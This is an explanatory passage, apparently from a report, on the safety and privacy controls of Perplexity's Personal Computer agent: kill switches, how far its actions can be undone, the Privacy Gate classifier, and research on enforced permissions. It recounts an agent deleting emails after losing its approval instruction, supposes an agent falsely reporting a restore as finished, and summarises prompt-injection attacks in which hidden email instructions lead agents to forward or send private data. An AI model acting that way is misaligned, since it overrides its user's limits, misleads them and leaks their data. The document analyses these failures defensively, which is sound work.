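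Stopping the agent abruptly can also cause harm. If it deletes an email before it has finished saving the attachment, stopping it at that point may leave the email missing from the inbox and the attachment unsaved. A list of completed and unfinished steps would help the user repair this, but no report mentions one.

Whether a scheduled task can continue after the user's computer shuts down depends on where it runs. Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Cowork* explains that these tasks run remotely, even when the computer is asleep or the Claude app is closed. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks* separates cloud tasks from those that need local files, which run only while the computer is on and the desktop app is open. It also explains how to pause or delete a task. Customers of both companies can therefore work out which tasks would survive a shutdown, but the coverage does not establish whether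 Perplexity's Automations continue in the cloud after the Mac is turned off.

### What users can switch off themselves

A user who can't find the kill switch, or doesn't trust it, can cut off parts of the agent's access. The table shows what each step should do, based on how the product works, but nobody appears to have published a test of these steps.

| Step | What it should stop | What it may leave running |
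|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the Mac from the internet | Commands from Perplexity's cloud to the Mac | Cloud sub-agents, connectors and anything in local mode |
| Shut down the Mac | All work on the Mac, including in Comet | Cloud sub-agents, connectors and scheduled cloud jobs |
| Turn off the app's Accessibility permission | Control of other Mac apps through that permission | Connectors and the agent's own file tools |
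| Revoke the Gmail connector in the Google account | Access to Gmail through the connector | Apple Mail, and Gmail in a signed-in browser |
| Sign out of websites in Comet | Actions through those accounts in the browser | Connectors and Mac apps |
| Delete scheduled tasks in Perplexity | Future runs | Possibly a run that has already started |

Disconnecting the Mac from the internet has become a less reliable way to stop the agent. When the agent depended on cloud models, it would soon have run out of instructions once disconnected, but October's local mode also works offline, according to Voorhees. An agent running in that mode couldn't send an email while disconnected, but it could still delete a folder.

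Withdrawing macOS permissions may also be too slow to stop an incident in progress, so it is more useful for preventing another. The University of Michigan's *Grant App Permissions on macOS Privacy Settings* says users may have to quit and relaunch an app before a change to Screen Recording or some other permissions takes effect.

The best first step depends on where the damage is. If emails are disappearing through a connector, the user should revoke its access in their Google account, which they can do from a phone. If files are disappearing from the Mac, they should shut it down. When the cause is unclear, they can shut down the Mac and then revoke the connectors from another device. Someone who is away from home can only revoke the connectors, unless they have arranged a way to turn off the Mac remotely. A smart plug would work, but cutting the power could damage a file that an app is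 saving.

It is safer to test the kill switch before an emergency. A user could set up a spare email account and a folder of dummy files, give Personal Computer a slow job involving both, and press the switch from a phone. If the files stop changing but emails keep moving, the switch does not stop work in the cloud. The user could then wait an hour and restart the Mac to see whether the job resumes.

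### Two minutes at five deletions a second

Even a perfect switch works only after somebody presses it. The number of items lost depends on the agent's speed, the time the user takes to notice, and the time it takes to stop the agent:

items lost = deletions per second × (seconds to notice + seconds to stop)

Suppose an agent deletes five items a second, and the user needs 90 seconds to notice and another 30 to stop it:

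5 × (90 + 30) = 600

Yue's case suggests that this speed is plausible but fast. If her agent deleted hundreds of emails in about three minutes, it averaged between one and five a second. The next table keeps the rate at five a second and changes the delays.

| Situation | Time to notice | Time to stop | Items lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting example | 90 seconds | 30 seconds | 600 |
| The same user with an instant switch | 90 seconds | None | 450 |
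| A phone alert helps the user notice sooner | 15 seconds | 30 seconds | 225 |
| The user notices at once but needs three minutes to reach the Mac | None | 3 minutes | 900 |
| The user is asleep | 8 hours | 30 seconds | 144,150, or everything the agent can reach |

In this example, an instant switch saves 150 items, while an alert saves 375. Perplexity has said more about the switch than about any alert that would prompt the user to press it. MacRumors reported that the agent's actions are visible so that users can step in, but this helps only if they are watching. If Google has already accepted a request covering 500 emails, pressing the switch won't save them.

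### Which actions are reversible?

In May, MacRumors repeated the claim that the agent's actions are reversible, but no review appears to have tested it. Taken literally, the claim cannot be true of everything the agent does. The table lists the usual options for undoing actions, including Apple's and Google's time limits for taking back a message.

| Action | Can the user reverse it? |
|---|---|
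| Renaming a file | Yes, if the user or the software knows the old name |
| Deleting a file | Yes, while a copy is in the Trash or a backup |
| Overwriting a document | Only if an earlier version or a backup exists |
| Sending an email in Gmail | For 5 to 30 seconds, depending on the user's setting |
| Sending an email in Apple Mail | For 10 seconds by default, or up to 30 |
| Sending an iMessage | For two minutes, and the user can edit it for 15 |
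| Submitting a web form | Only if the organisation allows a correction or withdrawal |
| Making a payment | Only through a cancellation, refund or dispute |

The claim is most believable for files on the Mac, but even there it depends on preparation. Renaming one file back is easy, but to reverse 600 renames, the software would have to save each old name before changing it.

If the agent moves a file to the Trash in Finder, the user can recover it until someone empties the Trash, or for 30 days if macOS is set to clear old items automatically. But agents often work through system commands, and the standard command for deleting a file skips the Trash, so the user needs a backup to get the file back. Time Machine, the Mac's built-in backup tool, normally makes one every hour if its disk is available, so the user could still lose the last hour's work.

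An overwritten document can be worse than a deleted one because nothing appears to be missing. If the agent replaces last year's figures in a spreadsheet with this year's, the user may not notice for months. Some Mac apps save earlier versions automatically, but a script that replaces the whole file may bypass that feature. Perplexity could make these changes reversible by copying each file before the agent edits it, but it has not publicly described doing so.

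Users have much less time to undo a message. Gmail and Apple Mail hold an email for a few seconds after the user clicks Send, and the user can cancel it only during that delay. They do not retrieve it once it reaches the recipient. The feature was designed for a person who spots a mistake just after clicking. Gmail's delay also works only in its own apps, so an email that an agent sends through a connector probably leaves immediately.

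A user can withdraw an iMessage after delivery, but the recipient may already have read it and will see a notice that the sender withdrew a message. Devices running Apple software from before autumn 2022 keep the message, and SMS texts cannot be withdrawn. A user who took two minutes to notice and stop a runaway agent would be too late to cancel most of its emails but could still withdraw its more recent iMessages, one at a time.

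Undoing a submitted form or a payment usually requires a new action to offset it. The agent could cancel a hotel booking, but the hotel may keep the deposit. A cardholder can dispute a purchase, but the bank may reject the dispute if the cardholder authorised the agent to shop. Money sent by bank transfer is often harder to recover. Withdrawing a job application does not make the employer forget what was in it, nor can the agent make someone forget private information it sent them by mistake.

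Ordinary software that works from saved copies and a complete list of changes would undo a task more safely than the model, because it would not have to rely on the model's memory. If a user asked Personal Computer to put everything back, the model would need an accurate list of what it had changed. After a long task, compaction could have removed part of that list, just as it removed Yue's instruction. The model might then restore 550 of 600 files and report that it had finished.

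## Which data leaves the Mac?

Users cannot take back data once another company's servers have received it. How much Perplexity receives depends on where the AI models run. In the original design, cloud models receive whatever data a task requires. September's Hybrid Compute keeps some of that data on the Mac, and October's local mode keeps it there unless the user agrees to send it.

### A file and an iMessage in the original design

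In May a Perplexity spokesperson told MacTech that Personal Computer gives "that cloud agent access to the local environment". The agent's models are in the cloud, so the contents of a document have to leave the Mac to reach them.

When a user asks for a summary of a lease in a selected folder, the app on the Mac finds and opens the file, then sends the text, or at least the relevant passages, to Perplexity's servers. A model there writes the summary, which comes back to the Mac. Cult of Mac warned in March that the product routes files and potentially sensitive work through Perplexity's cloud.

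iMessages that the agent reads also go to Perplexity. Apple encrypts iMessages so that only the devices in the conversation can read them, but the agent reads a message after the Mac has decrypted it. If the user asks what their brother wrote about Sunday, his message goes to Perplexity, although he may never have heard of the product.

Other companies may receive the text too. Castellano explains in *What is Personal Computer?*, a Perplexity help page, that the service chooses automatically among more than 20 leading models. The user therefore may not know in advance which company's model will process the lease. Gomez writes in *Are third-party model providers training on my data?* that Perplexity's agreements with providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit them from keeping the data or training on it. That page predates Personal Computer by more than a year and names only those two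 companies.

### Storage and training

Perplexity keeps more than its providers do. Perplexity's *Data retention and privacy for enterprise organizations and users* describes a seven-day deletion policy for uploaded files, but the policy does not cover the thread around them. Perplexity could delete an uploaded lease after a week and still hold a summary in the thread with the address, the rent and the landlord's name. It is unclear whether a file the agent reads from a Mac folder counts as an upload. Perplexity's directory entry for the Computer app in Slack lists the storage period as indefinite.

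Individual and business accounts differ most on training. The table combines information from Perplexity's help pages with a summary of its July 2026 Privacy Notice in *Perplexity AI privacy policy* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to such documents.

| Use of the data | Free, Pro and Max | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity trains on prompts and uploads | Yes, unless the user opts out | No |
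| Perplexity trains on the content of emails | No | No |
| Outside model providers train on the data | No | No |

ConductAtlas lists an exclusion for email but none for text messages, so a Pro subscriber's iMessages may have less protection than the same words in an email. The summary also leaves open whether the exclusion still applies after the agent copies an email's contents into a report.

The opt-out is confusingly called "AI Data Retention", though Perplexity's help page on data collection describes it as a control over training. Switching it off does not delete saved threads. The setting applies only to future data, according to Cape (2026), a phone company that markets itself on privacy, so a user who objects to training should switch it off before the first task. Terms.Law, which analyses legal documents, found no dedicated training opt-out in the Privacy Notice's section on choices.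 It also found that Perplexity commits to granting deletion requests only where the law requires it, and may keep data in backups.

### How Hybrid Compute decides what stays

A Hybrid Compute task still starts in the cloud, where a large model plans the work and searches the web. When a step involves private material, a smaller model on the Mac can take over. Voorhees reported that the user picks the coordinating cloud model, but Perplexity chooses the other cloud models that help it.

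Perplexity's Privacy Gate runs on the Mac and checks prompts, tool output, memory and logs before they go to the cloud, according to MacTech's *Perplexity introduces hybrid computing on the Mac* (2026). Cult of Mac's *Perplexity Hybrid Compute splits AI tasks between your Mac and the cloud* lists four possible outcomes: the gate can keep a step on the Mac, mask sensitive details, refuse the action or ask the user. Passwords, payment card numbers and government IDs get the strictest treatment.

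Masking means replacing a detail with a stand-in. According to Perplexity's website, quoted in Hall's *Perplexity launches privacy-minded ‘hybrid compute’ AI feature for Mac*, the Mac masks names, addresses and account numbers and restores them when the answer returns. For example, the cloud model might read that "Person A" owes rent, while the user sees the tenant's real name.

The gate relies on a classifier, a small AI model that Perplexity trained to recognise sensitive text and then released publicly. Perplexity's *pplx-pii-masking*, the page that documents it, describes two judgements. In the first, the classifier labels every token (a word or part of a word). It looks for nine kinds of information: names, account numbers, private web addresses, dates, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, secrets and other personal information. Each kind has four labels, for a token that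 begins an item, continues it, ends it or is the whole item. One further label marks ordinary text:

9 × 4 + 1 = 37 labels

The software then picks the most likely sequence that follows the rules, so an item cannot end before it begins. The classifier's second judgement is a single sensitivity score between 0 and 1 for the whole conversation. On its page, Perplexity gives no cut-off for that score and does not explain how the Mac app combines it with the labels.

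The nine kinds do not include health information. A sentence such as "The biopsy found cancer" contains no name, date or number, so the gate could catch it only through the overall score or the category for other personal information. No published test shows how well it does that.

Perplexity therefore defines what counts as "sensitive", but the user can overrule it. Engadget's *Perplexity's Hybrid Compute splits sensitive tasks between cloud and local AI* reports that users can review the files the gate has marked to stay local before the work begins, and check for anything it missed. They can also send flagged material to the cloud. A business's administrator can set one policy for the whole organisation and see a full record of what leaves each device. That record would fill part of the gap in Perplexity's audit logs, but the launch coverage does not say that individual subscribers get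 it.

### When the gate is wrong

If the gate flags something harmless, the user may get a worse answer. Jon Staff, who oversees Perplexity's Mac products, told Engadget that output from the leading cloud models would "almost always" be better.

Sensitive data that the gate misses goes to the cloud. According to Perplexity's own figures, which Gear Live (2026) reported, the gate's classifier finds about 97% of sensitive items in short passages but roughly 69% in documents longer than 10,000 characters.

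Take a folder of 12 medical letters, each with 3,000 characters and ten identifying details, or 120 details in all. If the classifier does as well on each letter as it does on short passages, it misses about four:

120 × (1 − 0.97) = 3.6

If the app checks the folder as one long document, and the lower figure applies, the classifier misses about 37:

120 × (1 − 0.69) = 37.2

The classifier accepts at most 4,096 tokens at once, roughly 3,000 English words, so the app has to split a text as long as this one. Perplexity has not publicly described how it does this.

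These misses matter much more for masking than for keeping whole files on the Mac. The gate has to find all ten details to mask a letter properly, but it may need to find only one to keep the letter local, if a single detection is enough to flag the whole file. The safety of Hybrid Compute therefore depends on whether the gate masks a given file or keeps it local, and Perplexity has not published the rule for that choice.

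A missed detail may also leave the Mac repeatedly. Agents commonly send the whole conversation with each request to the model. *CAMP* (2026), a paper on privacy in long conversations, points out that an unmasked name therefore goes out every time. Perplexity's gate also checks memory and logs, which gives it more chances to catch the name, but a classifier that missed it once may well miss it again in the same text.

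Even perfect masking does not make a letter anonymous. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) examines how AI agents can combine harmless-looking details from redacted interviews and chat logs with public information to narrow down who someone is. A rare illness, a small town and an occupation might be enough. Perplexity also knows whose account sent the request, so masking the account holder's name protects them more from outside model providers than from Perplexity.

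Some data may never pass through the gate. Mail from a Gmail connector bypasses the Mac, so the gate probably cannot check it before it reaches the cloud. Perplexity also has not made clear whether anything checks requests typed on an iPhone before they get there.

Hybrid Compute keeps sensitive data on the device only if the gate recognises it and the user decides to keep it local. *Your files stay put* (Nuñez, 2026) described the system more broadly, as one that keeps sensitive data from ever leaving the device. Voorhees saw Perplexity demonstrate the feature but had not tried it, and no independent test of the gate appears to be public.

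### Local mode and Portable Computer

In local mode, the model and the agent both run on the Mac. Perplexity recommends at least 36 GB of memory for this mode, compared with a 24 GB minimum for Hybrid Compute. According to Voorhees, the models are Qwen 3.6, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and PPLX Pro, Perplexity's modified version of Qwen 3.6.

Hall reported that files go to the cloud only if the user approves. Requiring approval protects private data better than the gate does, because an unapproved document stays on the Mac even if no classifier flags it as sensitive.

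The protection weakens once the user allows cloud use. Browsing the web and using online apps require the cloud, and Nicolas (2026) reported in *Perplexity Computer* that allowing it makes more than 15 outside models available. Perplexity has not publicly specified whether one approval covers a single file, a whole task or everything that follows. A web search can also disclose private information without sending a file. If the agent looks up the side effects of a drug named in a letter, the search suggests that someone takes it.

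Portable Computer is a separate product that works in a similar way. Perplexity launched it on 25 August for Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop supercomputer, and for Linux machines with Nvidia RTX graphics chips. *Perplexity partners with Nvidia to launch Portable Computer* (Nuñez, 2026) explained that tasks start on the device and the system asks before it uses the cloud. Users can still connect it to Gmail, Google Drive, Slack and GitHub, according to Tom's Guide.

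### Summarising the medical letters

Suppose the 12 letters are about the user's mother. The user asks the agent to summarise them and email the summary to the user's sister, Anna, through Apple Mail. In local mode, the user approves sending nothing to the cloud.

| Data | Original design | Hybrid Compute | Local mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | Goes to Perplexity and probably a model provider | Goes to them too, perhaps with Anna's name masked | Stays on the Mac |
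| The letters | Their text goes to Perplexity and probably a model provider | Stay if the gate flags them and the user chooses the local model. Otherwise their text goes, perhaps masked | Stay on the Mac |
| The summary | A cloud model writes it, and Perplexity keeps it in the thread | Stays only if the local model writes it and the app does not return it to the cloud | Stays on the Mac until the agent emails it |
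| The email | Goes to the email provider and Anna | Goes to the email provider and Anna | Goes to the email provider and Anna |

In the original design, a Pro subscriber who has not opted out may also be contributing the mother's letters to training. The mother cannot opt out herself because she has no Perplexity account. ConductAtlas notes that Perplexity may share health data with service providers, connected apps and outside AI models when people use its health-related services.

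The summary is the hardest item to trace in Hybrid Compute. The local model can read all 12 letters without sending them anywhere, but the cloud model coordinates the task and may need the summary to write the email. The gate should check the summary before it leaves the Mac and could replace the mother's name with a stand-in, but the diagnosis might still reach the cloud model.

### What local processing does not prevent

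The last row of the table is the same in every column. Local processing reduces what Perplexity and its model providers receive, but it does not prevent the agent from making mistakes. If the user has two contacts called Anna and the agent picks the wrong one, a colleague learns the mother's diagnosis, even if local mode keeps it from Perplexity.

The same applies to files. If the agent mistakes two letters for duplicates and deletes one, the loss is the same whether the model ran in a data centre or on the Mac. A local model might make such mistakes more often. Staff was comparing the quality of finished work, not safety, but a weaker model may also be worse at telling two similar letters apart or resisting a hostile instruction hidden in one of them.

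A user could also confuse the two kinds of permission. Perplexity says that local mode asks for approval before sending data to its cloud. An email sent through Apple Mail goes to the email provider instead, so it may not trigger that request. The user would need a separate prompt showing Anna's full address, and the coverage of local mode does not mention one.

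## What stronger controls exist, and what do they cost the user?

The strongest controls on an agent work even if its model doesn't follow them. Summer Yue's instruction to wait for her approval depended on the model following it, and it failed when the model lost track of it. Separate software can enforce a limit by checking each action before it happens and blocking any that would break the limit.

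Such a limit is possible because the model only writes requests and separate software carries them out, so a developer can add a check in between. If a task allows email only to a landlord's address, ordinary code can check the address in each request. A hidden instruction may cause the model to write a different address, but it cannot change the check, so the email is blocked.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organisations, argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component. Training the model to behave better helps but doesn't prevent every failure. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to use only the access each task needed. The rate at which it exceeded that access fell from 4.56% to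 0.79%. If these were rates per task, a user who gave the agent ten tasks a day would see about 29 such errors a year, down from 166.

An enforced limit can also fail, because it stops only what its rule covers. The address check would not detect that the agent had attached the wrong file. In some controls, such as Perplexity's Privacy Gate, software enforces the decision but an AI model helps to make it. None of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed fully achieved all three qualities they looked for: little work for the user, precisely defined rules and predictable enforcement.

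### Which of Perplexity's controls are enforced?

Public evidence does not confirm that any of Perplexity's four main controls works regardless of what the model outputs. Perplexity may well enforce some of them in code, but it has not published enough detail to show this.

| Control | What enforcement would require | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Code that holds an action back until the user answers | Perplexity has not explained how the software picks the actions |
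| Folder selection | A check by macOS, or one that covers every tool | No source confirms either |
| Audit trail | It records actions and does not limit them, but software outside the model should write it | Perplexity documents no entries for actions on the Mac |
| Kill switch | Code that stops the tools without consulting the model | No report shows how it works |

The evidence is better for some other limits: macOS's privacy permissions, the separation of Perplexity's cloud sandbox from the Mac's disk, and the block that stops Comet's agent from opening local files.

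### One email to a landlord

Suppose a user tells Personal Computer, "Reply to my landlord with the lease attached." The landlord's email is in Gmail and the lease is a PDF on the Mac. The table compares the least access this task needs with standing access to all mail, messages and files.

| Resource | Least access | Standing access |
|---|---|---|
| Reading mail | The landlord's email and earlier messages in the same conversation | The whole mailbox |
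| Sending mail | One reply to the landlord, with one attachment | Any number of emails to anyone |
| Files | Finding the lease and attaching it | Reading and changing every file |
| Messages | None | Every conversation |
| Duration | Until the reply goes out | Until the user withdraws access |

The model may not need to read the lease, since other software can attach a file by name. It would need to read it only if the name were unclear, for example about whether the lease was this year's or last year's.

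A hostile instruction in the landlord's email could lead an agent with the least access to word the reply badly or include details from the conversation, but the reply could go only to the landlord. The same instruction could lead an agent with standing access to send tax returns to a stranger.

Connectors usually cannot offer access this narrow. They rely on OAuth, the standard behind the "Allow access" pages on many websites, which divides access into permissions called scopes. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports that Google publishes the scopes that authorise each operation across 517 of its programming interfaces, but lets developers choose among them. Even a narrow scope normally permits a kind of action, such as sending email, without restricting the recipient or attachment.

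### Permission for one task

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, propose a system called PAuth, in which the user's request itself grants the permission. In their main example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. PAuth handles the request in four steps:

1. The user digitally signs the request, so the agent cannot alter it, and each bank receives a copy.
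2. At each bank, a language model with no access to outside content translates the request into a short program.
3. Ordinary code works out from that program which action the bank should expect. Chase should expect a payment to Citi of a quarter of the balance.
4. Each bank signs the figures it supplies, so the agent cannot invent them. If Citi reports a balance of $1,200, Chase accepts a payment of 1,200 / 4 = $300. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user.

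Once the task is complete, the agent has no permission left to use.

The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 deliberately wrong actions, such as payments to the wrong account. It stopped all 634 by asking the user, so a careless yes would still let a wrong action through. The agent finished all 100 tasks without asking any questions when the requests gave every detail, and 71 with the original, looser wording. One of the looser requests, "check and update my rent payment for the next month", did not give the new rent.

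The landlord request is vague in the same way, because "my landlord" and "the lease" do not specify an email address or a file. Under PAuth, the agent could look up both and ask the user to confirm a more exact request. But the system cannot predict the wording of a reply that the model hasn't written yet, so Gmail would probably ask the user to approve that too.

The translation step cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task on average, depending on the model. The harder requirement is that each online service must adopt PAuth or let a trusted intermediary enforce it. Each service also sees the full text of the request, so if a task involved a bank and a doctor, each would learn about the user's business with the other.

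*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system that needs no help from online services. Before the agent starts each task, a separate model writes rules for it. That model receives the request and trusted information such as email addresses and file names, but not the contents of emails, where an attacker could hide instructions. Ordinary code then checks every command against the rules. For the landlord request, the rules might allow one email to the landlord's address and forbid all deletion.

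Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on an agent that could use files and email.

| Rules | Tasks completed, of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Fixed rules that forbid only deletion | 12.2 |
| Conseca's rules for each task | 12.0 |
| Fixed rules that forbid any change | 0 |

With Conseca, the agent therefore completed about two fewer tasks out of 20, partly because Conseca blocked steps that were convenient but unnecessary, such as creating an empty file before writing to it. The agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, so the comparison between the rows is more informative than the totals.

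The researchers also planted an email telling the agent to forward messages about security flaws. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. That exception matters because Perplexity promotes Personal Computer for answering incoming mail. If the user lets the agent take its tasks from the inbox, nobody can write narrow rules in advance.

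Predicting what a task needs is also difficult. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small model to choose from 15 permissions for requests at an imaginary company. The model's choices removed 84.4% of the risk-weighted access that granting everything would have given, while limits based only on the employee's department removed 27.9%. But 21% of the test tasks lost at least one permission they needed, and Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should keep this rate below 10%. At ten tasks a day, the user would have to step in about twice a day, or those tasks would fail.

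### Rules on where private data may go

GAAP, an execution environment built by Stanley and colleagues, controls who may receive each piece of private data. For example, the user can let an agent read a lease but prevent it from sending the lease to anyone except the landlord.

GAAP makes the model write its plan as a simple program before acting. When the program opens a private file, GAAP attaches a label to the contents, and the label stays with them through every later step. If the agent copies a paragraph from the lease into an email, the email carries the lease's label. Before anything goes out, GAAP checks a database of the user's past decisions. If the user has never decided whether this recipient may have the lease, GAAP prompts the user and can save the answer.

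GAAP also logs what it has shared with each service. If the agent uploads the lease to a website in May and downloads a form from the same site in June, GAAP treats the form as possibly containing details from the lease. The company that runs the AI model also counts as an outside recipient, so a cloud model cannot read the landlord's email without the user's permission.

The researchers ran seven kinds of attack on 20 tasks. GAAP prevented every disclosure. All seven kinds succeeded on at least some tasks against an agent with no protection. Five succeeded against an agent protected by Conseca, and five against an agent protected by a second AI model acting as a judge. The researchers answered many of GAAP's questions automatically from permissions they had set beforehand, so the perfect score assumes a user who makes no mistakes.

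This protection makes the agent slower and more expensive. On two sets of ordinary tasks, 157 in all, the results were:

| Measure | No protection | GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 28 seconds | 188 seconds |
| Model cost for all tasks | $28.25 | $80.78 |
| Model cost per task | $0.18 | $0.51 |

In a separate run of 100 tasks, GAAP asked the user an average of 1.5 questions per task. Without its memory of past answers, it would have asked 3.8. Because 80 of these tasks were variations on the other 20, saved answers may have helped more than they would for a user with more varied requests. An extra 160 seconds matters little when the agent works overnight, but an unanswered question can delay a task until morning.

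Some tasks failed because the agent had to plan ahead. On the harder of the two task sets, GAAP's success rate was 10% lower than the unprotected agent's. In one case, a shop required a one-time code and a second payment attempt, but the agent's plan prohibited retrying the checkout.

GAAP only guards against disclosure, so a hostile email could still lead the agent to delete the lease. GAAP also relies on tools that specify what they will send and to whom. Personal Computer can control Mac apps through their windows, and a click on a Send button does not give GAAP that information. Perplexity would probably have to restrict such clicks or find another way to track them.

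### Tested workflows

An agent usually improvises a new plan for each request. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026) proposes that it instead choose from a shared library of tested workflows, which are reusable procedures with blanks for details such as a name or a date.

When a request matches nothing in the library, a team of AI agents would design a suitable workflow, test it, attack it to find weaknesses and release it gradually. Human experts could review the result. This would take much longer than improvising, but many users would benefit from the same work.

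The researchers consider a request to book the Airbnb that a friend, Bob, recommended by email. An improvising agent searches the inbox, where it may read a hostile message or pick the wrong Bob. In one possible workflow, a model only identifies emails that recommend accommodation, and the mail app adds a booking button if the link leads to a trusted site. The user chooses which booking to make. If a hostile email fools the model, the likely result is a misplaced booking button. A landlord workflow could let the user choose the contact and the file while the model writes only the text.

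Geambasu and colleagues have not built or measured the library, but studies of fixed workflows in narrower settings provide some evidence. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026), hand-built workflows were usually the most accurate and cost, on average, less than half as much as an improvising agent. *STAGE* (2026) reports that structured workflows raised success in all 18 comparisons, including banking and telecoms tasks, although extra checks and retries often made them more expensive. Removing the model altogether saves the most. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) estimates that an agent-led task uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens, while a fully fixed workflow uses none.

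These were mostly repeated tasks with known goals, which suit workflows best. For an unusual request, the strictest version of the library would either refuse the task or make the user wait for a new workflow. A looser version would improvise the first time and build a workflow for later requests, so the first user would get no extra protection. The system could also chain several workflows together, but that combination may be untested.

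### What operating systems do that agents do not

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents to operating systems, which have long had to run untrusted programs. In this comparison, the model is like an untrusted user, and the software around it is like the core of the operating system, which decides what that user may do.

One study examined OpenClaw and three similar open-source agents for nine established protections and found that each had only some of them. The table describes five of the most important gaps.

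| Protection | What it does in an operating system | What the researchers found in the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | Keeps one program from reading another's memory | All four put the results of different tools into one shared text |
| Least privilege | Gives each program only the access it needs | Permissions were limited or absent |
| Network filtering | Restricts where a program can send data | OpenClaw and Nanobot had none |
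| Protected logs | Stop ordinary programs from rewriting records | Most kept simple files that a malicious add-on could overwrite |
| Separation of data and code | Stops the computer from running data as a program | No widely adopted equivalent exists for language models |

The researchers then tried 16 attacks, all of which worked on OpenClaw. Eleven worked on NemoClaw (Nvidia's protective wrapper for OpenClaw), and seven each worked on IronClaw and Nanobot. Some attacks did not apply to IronClaw and Nanobot, which lacked the relevant features. All four agents sent unauthorised messages to outsiders, a serious weakness in software that handles a person's mail.

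When Pirch and colleagues replaced OpenClaw's original model with GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 attacks worked, which suggests that the choice of model can matter a good deal. However, they did not rewrite the failed attacks for the stronger model, which an attacker would do. They still conclude that the choice of model made little difference to many of the attacks, and that protection has to come from the software around the model.

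The paper did not test Personal Computer and excluded managed products with more tightly controlled software, so these scores do not apply to it. The findings do suggest questions for Perplexity, such as whether its folder check runs with the same privileges as the software that processes incoming text. The check on file access did in all four agents tested. If Perplexity's does too, an attacker who takes control of the app could bypass it.

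The researchers are fairly optimistic because any protection that one of the four agents already has could be added to those that lack it without new research. Isolating the text that a model reads is harder, because an agent often needs the result of one step to carry out the next.

### The case for a looser agent

People want a general assistant partly because they cannot list its tasks in advance. The landlord's email might also ask for proof of insurance from another folder, or link to a form on a website. An agent with access only to the lease would have to stop and ask, while one with standing access could finish the job. Geambasu and colleagues make the same point about rules written in advance. If Bob's email links to a shared document with the booking details, the agent may not have permission to open it.

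A rule that suits most people can also be wrong for some. Michael and Roesner give the example of a product that sends passport details only to recognised airlines. That rule would protect many customers but get in the way of someone who books through a small travel agency.

*SemaClaw* (2026), which describes another personal agent, argues that requiring approval for every tool call would make an agent unusable. SemaClaw takes internal steps, such as searching its memory, without asking, but by default it asks before each file operation or contact with an outside service. Even this would produce several prompts for the landlord's email, and people pay less attention as prompts accumulate.

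Tight limits can work without more approval prompts. In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three tool calls, so a user checking every call would have had to give at least three approvals for each of those tasks. PAuth needed only a clear request at the start, which means more work for the user before the task begins but less while it runs.

That works for the landlord's email, but not for "complete everything on my to-do list", one of Perplexity's own examples. The software cannot set narrow limits until it has read the list, and some items may depend on emails it has not opened. It could set new limits for each item, but it would have to ask the user about the vague ones. If the user is asleep, those items wait until morning, while an agent with standing access could finish them overnight but might get some of them wrong.
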